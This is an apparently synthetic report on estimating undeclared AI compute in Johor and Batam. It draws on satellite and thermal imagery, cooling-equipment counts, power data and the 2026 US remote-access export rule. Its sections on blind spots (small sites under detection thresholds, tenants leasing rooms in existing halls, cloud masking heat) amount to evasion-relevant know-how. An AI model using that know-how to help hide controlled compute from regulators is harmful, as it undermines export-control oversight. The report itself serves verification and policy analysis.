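# Data-center construction and power data as signals of undeclared AI compute in Johor, Batam and other transit hubs

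## AI chip controls and the data centers around Singapore

An AI data center is a building that houses thousands of specialized processors and the equipment that powers and cools them. *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) puts the capacity of a medium-size data center at 40 to 50 megawatts, enough to use as much electricity in a year as about 125,000 homes, and that of the largest AI sites at up to 500 megawatts. Building at this scale requires land, a grid connection and permits, which leave traces in satellite images, electricity contracts and planning files. Outsiders can use these traces to estimate how much computing a site could hold.

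It is harder to say whether the same records also show who uses the machines. This has become a practical question in Singapore, in the Malaysian state of Johor just across a narrow strait, and on Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometers to the south. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced US-designed AI chips have rented them in this region, and US officials suspect that some chips went on to China. Places like these are called transit hubs, whether controlled chips pass through them or companies there host the chips for users in other countries. Those are quite different businesses, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

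### Which chips the United States controls

These processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and, in smaller numbers, AMD. They do many simple calculations at once. AI developers connect thousands of them to train a model, then use more to run the finished model for customers. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of these chips. It issued the first broad limits in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on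 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the TPP about the same for 8-bit numbers, on which the chip performs about twice as many operations per second. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse any license to send such chips to China. In January 2026 it made an exception for the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, and it now reviews those applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives a congressional committee's count of 879,000 chips approved for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.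 The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips were delivered.

So large Chinese companies have a legal route to good chips at home, at least on paper, but not to the best ones, which they look for abroad. Buying through a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the license requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that since November 2023 the requirement has depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination, so it also covers companies located outside China if their head office or ultimate parent is there. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the bureau confirmed in 2026 guidance that this requirement still applied.

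The remaining option was to rent chips. A company with no Chinese parent could buy them, install them in Malaysia and sell their use over a network. This arrangement, called remote access, lets customers use chips without possessing them. It splits up roles that a single firm often combines elsewhere. One company may operate the building, another may lease space and power in it (the tenant), a third may own the chips, and a fourth, in Beijing or Hangzhou, may run its models on them. The building permit and the electricity contract will usually name companies near the start of that chain.

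### Why building moved to Johor and Batam

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub and was for years the natural place to put the region's servers, but it imports both water and power. In 2019, when data centers were using 7% of the country's electricity and a great deal of water, the government stopped approving new ones. Investors went to neighboring areas where, as Chandler described it, land was cheap, energy abundant and the government eager. Singapore lifted the halt in January 2022, but the move was already under way, and the release of ChatGPT late that year created demand well beyond what Singapore had turned away.

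Malaysia worked to attract data centers. In 2023 its main electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, launched a fast-track scheme to cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three years to 12 months. In January 2025 Johor and Singapore signed an agreement on a joint special economic zone, with tax breaks and easier movement of goods and skilled workers across the border. Some individual projects are large. At Sedenak Tech Park, on a former oil palm plantation inland from the border crossing, the Singapore-based operator Princeton Digital Group opened the first phase of a 150-megawatt campus in 2024, and Yondr, from Amsterdam, was building a 300-megawatt campus.

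Chandler cites the market research firm DC Byte for a rise in Johor's data-center capacity from 10 megawatts to more than 1,500 in three years, and the advisory firm Baxtel for an increase from about a dozen data centers in 2022 to more than 40. Baxtel's count includes sites still under construction. The article does not make clear how much of the 1,500 megawatts was running, as distinct from merely announced, built or filled with machines.

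Proximity to Singapore explains only part of this growth. Online games, share trading and video need servers near their users because even milliseconds of delay make the service worse. Training a language model, by contrast, runs for days or weeks on a fixed body of data and doesn't depend on fast communication with users, so a developer can do it wherever power and land are cheap, even thousands of kilometers from its engineers and customers. Johor therefore competes for training work with sites all over the world.

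A training hub will have far more capacity than the people around it could use, whoever its customers are, so the size of the building boom is not by itself evidence of hidden Chinese users. Companies that had announced investments in Johor by 2025 included Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle and Nvidia from the United States, NTT Data from Japan and GDS Holdings from China, and a site serving any of them would have capacity beyond local demand.

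Like Johor, the Indonesian island of Batam has room to build and is close to Singapore, near enough for short undersea cables and a ferry commute. Its data centers are fewer and smaller than Johor's. The two places raise the same problem for export control, and US law has treated Malaysia and Indonesia alike since November 2026.

Limits on growth in Johor mean that some planned data centers may never be built. Johor Bahru's mayor, Mohd Noorazam Osman, told an investor conference that "we do not have enough water and power", and Malaysian authorities rejected a handful of projects in 2024 for failing efficiency and sustainability standards.

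### Permitted use, rental and diversion

A data hall in Johor with a few thousand Nvidia chips draws about five megawatts. An American cloud company might be running it for its own products, or a regional provider might be using it to serve banks and shops in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. Both uses are permitted, and U.S. officials don't object to them.

The same hall might serve a Chinese AI developer that logs in from China to use chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean firm. The chips never move. The roof, cooling units and substation look the same in satellite images, and electricity use is about the same because it depends on how hard the chips work, whatever the user's nationality. Physical evidence can establish that the hall exists and roughly how big it is, but an investigator needs records such as a lease, a company filing or a customer list to distinguish rental from permitted use.

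Diversion means moving controlled chips to a destination or user that the export rules do not allow. In this case, the papers name the Johor hall, but the chips continue to China, either after a stay in the hall or without ever reaching it. In principle this leaves a physical sign, because chips that have gone draw no power in Johor. If a country has imported many more chips than its data centers could run, diversion is one possible explanation. Another is that the chips are sitting unpowered in a warehouse because the building meant for them is late.

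One company can fall into more than one category. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and that US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Proof of either the rental business or the diversion would not establish the other.

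The distinction matters for policy because rented chips stay in a known building in a country the United States can negotiate with, and their owner can cut off the customer's access. Once chips have reached China, neither that country nor the United States can do much about them.

### The law before 19 November 2026

For most of the period in which Johor grew, renting computing capacity was generally treated as lawful. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting commercial goods that may have military uses. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not bar data centers from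 giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips required a license.

The reasoning depends on what counts as an export. A customer who logs in to a distant machine and runs a program receives results but no hardware. The bureau similarly reasoned that a company hosting software on a US server exported nothing by letting foreigners use it there, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

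Other accounts are more guarded. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the controls "do not clearly reach" computing rented through the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) refers to a "perceived" loophole. But nobody seems to have thought the old rules plainly prohibited rental, and Congress's actions fit that reading. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses these bills alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, an executive-branch measure from the last days of the Biden administration that took some limited steps against cloud access. The Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect. The bills show that critics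 of the older law thought it inadequate, but they do not settle what it meant, because legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove a doubt.

In 2025, a supplier could generally ship advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned company in Johor without a license, and that company could rent them to a developer in China. The supplier did need a license to sell the same chips to the developer's own Malaysian subsidiary, even if they were going into the same data hall. The treatment differed because the controls covered possession of the chips but not their rental.

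### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026, although the bureau's accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI", after an executive order changed the term.) It contains two new, independent license requirements that matter for Johor and Batam.

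One rule concerns the use of the chips and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, the group that the regulations label D:5. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is about 760 H100 chips drawing around a megawatt. A medium-size data center is dozens of times larger than that, so whether the rule applies will usually depend on who the customers are rather than on the size of the building.

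Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the license requirement works. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share work and data as a unified whole. A Chinese customer with 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings would exceed the threshold, though 400 in one building alone would not. An operator that bought its chips to serve Malaysian customers needs a license once it takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

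Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. That exemption could matter a lot in Southeast Asia, where Chinese shopping and video platforms have many users. A hall full of advanced chips used by a Chinese company may be legal if the chips run recommender systems, and counting chips or megawatts cannot show whether they are recommending videos or training a model.

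The other requirement is based on destination. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its own site in Johor without a license, while a Japanese or Malaysian operator there has to apply for one. The American company is still subject to the worldwide requirement if it rents to a Chinese developer above the threshold.

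Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". As of early December 2026 the deadline has not passed, so an unlicensed Chinese tenant in Johor is not yet evidence that anyone has missed it.

Lawyers dispute what the rule implies about rentals before November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the existing license requirement as covering chips exported "for" entities headquartered in China. But Holland & Knight described the earlier guidance as applying the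 requirement to chips "destined to" such entities. A server that a Malaysian firm buys to serve a Chinese tenant is destined to the Malaysian firm, but it is arguably for the tenant. On the broader reading, some past shipments to Johor needed a license that nobody sought.

The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the narrower reading, but less decisively than they might seem to, because they dealt with providing computing capacity and left hardware shipments under their own rules. The 90-day term also supports it, since such a term would be strange if the services had been unlawful from the start. Still, a company that rented to Chinese customers in 2024 cannot be sure it is legally safe, so it has a reason to say little about who those customers were.

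The rule is interim and may change again. It is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and President Trump seemed to go beyond it the day after it took effect. He told a briefing, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," and promised "tremendous penalties" without giving details (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The bureau has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further export controls.

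### Units, and what "undeclared" means

Estimates of computing capacity mix electrical and computing units, and two people can disagree widely just because one means the whole building and the other means the machines inside it. The table explains the terms using a hypothetical site in Johor.

| Term | Meaning | Imaginary site |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted demand | The maximum power a utility has agreed to supply | 50 megawatts |
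| Peak PUE | Total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity, typically 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.25 |
| IT power | The electrical power available to computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead | 50 ÷ 1.25 = 40 megawatts |
| Metered load | The power the site actually draws | 18 megawatts, with half the halls empty |
| H100-equivalent (H100e) | The computing performance of one H100, used to add up different chips | 1,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, make 2,000 H100e |
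| Residual capacity | What remains after subtracting every identified use, including local, regional and US customers and empty halls | Unknown until someone identifies the tenants |

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) describes a site during its hottest hours, when cooling demand is highest, so it is higher than the yearly averages that operators tend to publish. Johor lies almost on the equator, and its data centers need far more energy for cooling than those in cold countries, so applying a northern European PUE to a Malaysian site overestimates its chip count. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have about the same TPP, but the H200's larger and faster memory makes it better at many tasks.

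"Undeclared compute" means AI computing whose existence, size or end user is not disclosed to the authorities that control the chips. The existence of a data center in Johor is rarely in doubt, since operators announce their campuses to attract customers and the local council has the plans. Size is less certain because companies publish megawatts but seldom the number or type of chips. A Malaysian utility may know a site's precise load without officials in Washington ever having seen the figure. The end user is the detail most often undeclared around Singapore.

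Before November 2026, this nondisclosure was mostly legal, because a firm in Johor that rented chips to a Chinese developer had no general duty to tell the US government. ABC News reported that the new rule requires data centers serving companies from China and the other listed countries to identify their end users. Anyone reading an old lease or power contract therefore has to check its date first, since an undisclosed tenant that was ordinary commercial discretion in 2025 could be a violation in March 2027.

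## Finding data centers and dating their construction from satellite images

To find a data center, researchers usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a land record that narrows the search to a county or an industrial park, because scanning satellite images of a whole country would take too long. They then use images to find the exact spot. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, has described this method using an example from Mississippi.

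### Epoch AI's search of Madison County

Epoch's researchers learned from the New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and read that some of them were in Madison County. They looked over satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could have been data centers, and confirmed that they were by matching them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

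The search worked because the researchers already knew the county and what Amazon's buildings look like. Large cloud companies tend to repeat a design, so one confirmed building helps identify others. A small firm building its first data hall in Johor has no earlier one to compare it with.

Data centers often cluster, so a search for one can turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites. The same approach should work in Johor's technology parks, where several operators build close together. When images aren't enough to locate a site, the researchers go back to text and use AI tools to search for documents, such as permit applications, that give a precise address.

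Analysts probably can't find data centers in satellite images without a lead. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database warned that even very large data centers may look too generic to find from scratch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the 13 US sites in the database at launch held about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Because coverage is incomplete, a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that the site doesn't exist, particularly outside the United States.

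### What each kind of image can show

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days and provide free images at a resolution of 10 meters, meaning that each pixel covers a 10-meter square of ground. A data hall of 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 pixels, so it is easy to see, as is the bare soil exposed when the site is cleared. A cooling unit a few meters wide is smaller than a pixel and can't be made out.

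At 10-meter resolution, the difficulty is telling data halls from other large-roofed buildings such as warehouses, which have much the same outline. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) found large warehouse halls relatively easy to detect in Sentinel-2 images, although simpler methods could confuse their roofs with the surrounding paving.

Software can do part of the sorting. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven image-recognition models could name the type of facility at the center of Sentinel images 600 meters across. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers, a measure that combines the share of its "data center" labels that were right with the share of real data centers it caught. The test was much easier than a real search, because every image was centered on a known piece of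 infrastructure and the alternatives were things like airports, railway stations and solar farms, with no warehouses or factories.

The next step is to buy a sharper image of the candidate site. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends 50 centimeters per pixel or finer for recognizing the main equipment, and Epoch uses 30 centimeters or finer to count the fans on each cooling unit. The study gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Johor covers about 19,000 square kilometers, so one complete image would cost at least $285,000, which is why searchers start with free images. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell archived images and will also point a satellite at a site on request, though archived images are easier to get than new ones.

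Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected sunlight, and from orbit they produce much coarser images.

| Source | Ground covered by one pixel | How often images arrive | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 meters | About every five days, if the sky is clear | Cleared land, large roofs, approximate dates |
| Commercial satellites | 30 to 50 centimeters | On request, or whenever the archive has one | Cooling units, generators, substations |
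| Landsat thermal (free) | About 100 meters | Every 16 days for one satellite | Average surface temperature of a large site |
| HotSat-2 thermal (commercial) | 3.5 meters | On request | Heat from individual roofs and cooling plants |
| Drones | A few centimeters | Whenever someone has permission to fly | Exact equipment types, and whether they are running |

### How a data center differs from a warehouse

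Epoch looks for a combination of three features. The first is cooling equipment, which at a modern AI data center is usually too big to fit indoors. The equipment consists of rectangular units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, several feet across, and the Federation of American Scientists study uses AirTrunk's data center at Iskandar Puteri, in Johor, as one of its examples. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers covered with many small fans.

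Backup generators are the second feature. They are usually diesel-powered and appear as thin rectangles in evenly spaced rows beside the hall, sometimes with exhaust stacks but without the fans of a cooling unit. The third is a substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and metal frames. In China it is often inside a plain building with cables coming out, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put it indoors to protect it from the heat. A site in Johor could therefore be a data center even if it has no open-air substation.

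Each feature is common on its own. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have chillers, and a substation next to a data hall may serve the factory across the road. A warehouse of the same size usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges and little else.

A large amount of cooling equipment for a building's size can also indicate a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites US survey data showing that 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but give off some 10 megawatts of heat. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be very unusual if it were not a data center.

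The Federation of American Scientists study used an image of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to show how the features look together. It identified three substations, both types of cooling equipment, backup generators and the gas turbines that supplied some of the power. Two of the substations matched locations the local utility had already published. Colossus was already known to be a data center, so the example tested only whether its equipment could be labeled correctly, and doesn't show whether the method can find unknown sites.

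A simple count also showed that xAI had more turbines in Memphis than it had permission for. Photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines, while xAI had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and the study counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

### Dating each stage of construction

Data-center builders usually clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, install cooling and substations, and then test the equipment. Satellite images can date each step only to the interval between two images. If the roof is missing in an image from 1 March and present in one from 1 April, the builders added it sometime in between.

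Land clearing is the easiest stage of construction to date because plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and bare soil doesn't. Software can look for a sudden fall in near-infrared relative to red light across a series of Sentinel-2 images. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov found a detectable break at 19 large sites and a substantial loss of vegetation confined to the data center's footprint at 14 sites. The losses were clearest where forest had stood. The method should therefore work well on Johor's oil palm plantations, although replanting old palms or starting a housing estate would produce the same signal.

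Cloud makes the intervals longer. If one in five Sentinel-2 passes over a site in Johor is clear, usable images will arrive about every 25 days on average, and a long wet spell could leave a gap of months. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret. In tests by Guthrie and colleagues, one family of models averaged 55.9% across ten types of infrastructure with Sentinel-2 images and 36.1% with radar.

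The Federation of American Scientists study used dated images to check a developer's public statements. In October 2024 Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data-center company, announced a 100-megawatt facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It said that work had begun and that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. The first claim was true, since an image from May 2024 already showed fenced construction yards, and a Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground.

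On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and images from late May and June still showed builders laying the base. The frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But its original schedule was too optimistic, and by April the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Announcements from Johor deserve the same check, since operators there also have reasons to appear ahead of schedule.

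Images taken before the roof goes on are worth keeping. The study suggests that the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the builders planned, which could help later estimates of capacity. Once the roof is on, the remaining evidence is outside. Installed cooling is a better sign than a finished shell that a hall is close to operating, because operators have little reason to buy expensive chillers long before they need them. But a hall with a roof, chillers and a substation may still lack a grid connection, servers or a customer.

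A site in the United States shows how large that gap can be. SynMax, which sells satellite-based monitoring of construction projects, reviewed drone images from 9 March 2026 of a 50-megawatt hall on the Vineland Data Center campus. The rooftop cooling was fully installed and the reported startup date was October 2025, but SynMax concluded from the thermal images that the hall was not operating. Anyone relying on the reported date and an ordinary photograph would have counted 50 megawatts of working capacity when there was apparently none, five months after the supposed start. This is one vendor's judgment about one building, but counting idle halls as working capacity is the mistake that an analyst of Johor most needs to avoid.

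### Looking for heat

Infrared images could in principle show whether a data hall is running, since almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called infrared "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because their heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested looking for a temperature that stays steady through the day, as it might if machines run around the clock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said more cautiously that satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, could help find hidden sites, especially if inspectors can follow up. These claims are based on physics and precedent, not on tests of data centers.

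The free images are too coarse for most of this work. Landsat, the long-running US satellite program, records surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel, with an accuracy of about 3°C according to *HeatMat* (2026). One pixel can cover part of a roof, a row of chillers and a parking lot. In one exploratory example, HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported research team, looked at Landsat images of a large data center in Atlanta as a way to judge its heat load.

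The largest set of measurements comes from a study of more than 6,000 data centers, reported by Fortune (2026), which found that the temperature of the surrounding land rose by about 2°C on average and by 9°C in some cases. Averaging over thousands of sites can reveal an effect smaller than the error in a single image. But the study does not show that one Landsat image can distinguish a running hall from an idle one, because a typical rise of 2°C is within the 3°C error. The computers also may not cause all of the warming. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) explains that vegetation cools the ground through evaporation and shade, so replacing trees with concrete heats a site even if no servers are running.

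Much sharper thermal images have recently become available. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service that June. The satellite's pixels are 3.5 meters across, so about 800 fit inside one Landsat thermal pixel. This resolution is enough to separate a cooling plant from the roof next to it. An earlier image released by SatVu (2025) shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a working data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image is good evidence that thermal imaging can detect a large computing load and, because the site mines bitcoin, that heat alone won't identify AI.

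SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations shows when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any public announcement. The claim is plausible, but SatVu sells thermal imagery and gives no error rates. A proper test would have analysts judge from thermal images which of many full, half-full and idle halls were running, then compare their answers with power readings. Nobody appears to have published one. Until someone does, a cooling plant that looks bright in thermal images is reasonable evidence that a site has started up, but a poor guide to how many of its halls are full.

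Infrared imaging is harder in Johor and Batam than in Texas. Thick cloud blocks infrared. Partial cloud can be worse because it weakens the signal and makes the surface look cooler than it is, so an analyst who misses a thin layer could mistake a running data center for an idle one. Strong sun heats every roof and parking lot during the day, so night images should be more useful, and SatVu offers both. But tropical nights are warm and humid, so a chiller's exhaust contrasts less with its surroundings than on a cold night, and water vapor absorbs some of the infrared before it reaches the satellite.

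More frequent images would raise the odds of catching a clear night. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu hopes eventually to have enough satellites for up to 20 visits a day. Drones avoid much of the problem by flying below the cloud. They can take video and thermal images from the side, and Epoch has sometimes used drone footage to establish when a site began operating and exactly what equipment it uses. But drones show only the outside of a building and need permission to fly there, which an operator or government with something to hide is unlikely to give.

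### What the images miss

A search based on rooftop chillers will miss some large data centers because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch gives the example of Amazon's standard design, which has no visible fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such buildings to become rarer as chips produce more heat in less space.

Small sites are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report results from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It detected every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all of the smaller ones, though there were only four, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Still, it makes sense that small sites are harder to identify. A data center of about one megawatt can use the same air-cooled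 chillers as a hotel or office building, and one of about 0.1 megawatts fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

This is a problem for Johor because the US license requirement of November 2026 starts at roughly one megawatt, well below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Scher and Thiergart, discussing training runs split among many sites, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 US homes use, and think that a government could probably hide clusters of this size.

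A tenant may not need a new building. It can lease a few rooms in an older data center, or an operator can replace ordinary servers with AI servers. Either change might add a few chillers to the roof or leave the outside unchanged. In Johor, analysts are more likely to overlook a Chinese customer this way than by missing a secret campus.

Satellite images also don't reliably distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Scher and Thiergart thought satellites were unlikely to be able to do this. They noted that the cooling might differ, but that a determined government could easily hide the difference. More recent work has not solved this problem. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) classified data centers with a model trained on public disclosures about their infrastructure, and used the results only to screen for likely AI sites. Its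 definition of an "AI-oriented" data center also includes mixed-use buildings, where AI may account for only some of the load.

Even when Epoch is confident about a building and its equipment, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the chips or how many each customer has, because rental agreements are often secret. This happens even in the United States, where permits are searchable and the press is active, when American AI companies rent from American cloud providers.

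## Estimating megawatts and chips from cooling equipment

Operators can't easily hide how much heat a data center has to get rid of, even if they keep their customers' names secret. The cooling plant must remove nearly all the power that the computers consume, so its size limits how much computing the site can hold. Epoch AI uses this limit to estimate megawatts from the cooling units, and then chips from the megawatts. It has checked the first step against known figures, with fairly good results. The second step usually depends on an assumption about which chips are inside, and in Johor that assumption can change the answer more than the typical error in the cooling model.

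### From fans to megawatts

An analyst starts by identifying the type of cooling equipment, then counts the units and the fans on each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that predicts how much heat one unit can remove. The model uses the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch's researchers fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with one version for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

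IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A cooling unit's capacity is the heat it can remove, in megawatts. Power supplies and lighting in the building give off heat as well as the computers, and dividing by the cooling overhead removes their share. For the second formula, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value.

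Suppose a hall in Johor has 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, or 60 megawatts in all. If cooling capacity is 1.2 times IT power, the IT power is 50 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility needs 70 megawatts. An electricity contract for 70 megawatts would therefore be consistent with a cooling-based estimate of 50 megawatts of IT power.

The method can work well. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch's model used this to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure comes to about 212 megawatts, within 1% of the estimate.

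### How large the errors are

Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggested that any given estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

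The range of 77% to 118% probably somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch says the largest error was higher at first, and that it tuned the model using the reference data. A model adjusted to fit certain sites will usually do worse on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a match can mean that two methods share a mistake. Based on the product specifications alone, the true capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on operating conditions, though Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice.

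Johor's climate may add to the error. Chillers shed heat less easily into hot air, and cooling towers work less well in humid air because water evaporates more slowly, so the same unit might remove less heat in Johor than its specification suggests. The difference may be small, since builders in Nebraska also have to plan for hot summer afternoons. But most sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, and the database has no separate error rate for the tropics. Spare equipment could also inflate an estimate. Operators commonly install more cooling units than they need so that they can repair one without shutting down a hall, and the published formula has no separate term for spares.

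Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Cooling towers remove much more heat with the same fans because they evaporate water, while air-cooled condensers only blow air across coils.

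Epoch caught the Fairwater error because the result was absurd. If an analyst made the same mistake at a 40-megawatt site in Johor and got 120 megawatts, the result might seem plausible, because operators there announce campuses of several hundred megawatts. Low-level photographs taken from the side would help, as would a second kind of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources on power, including direct reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Analysts are likely to have fewer sources for most sites in Southeast Asia.

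### From megawatts to chips

If the analyst knows the IT power and the type of chip, a third formula gives the number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

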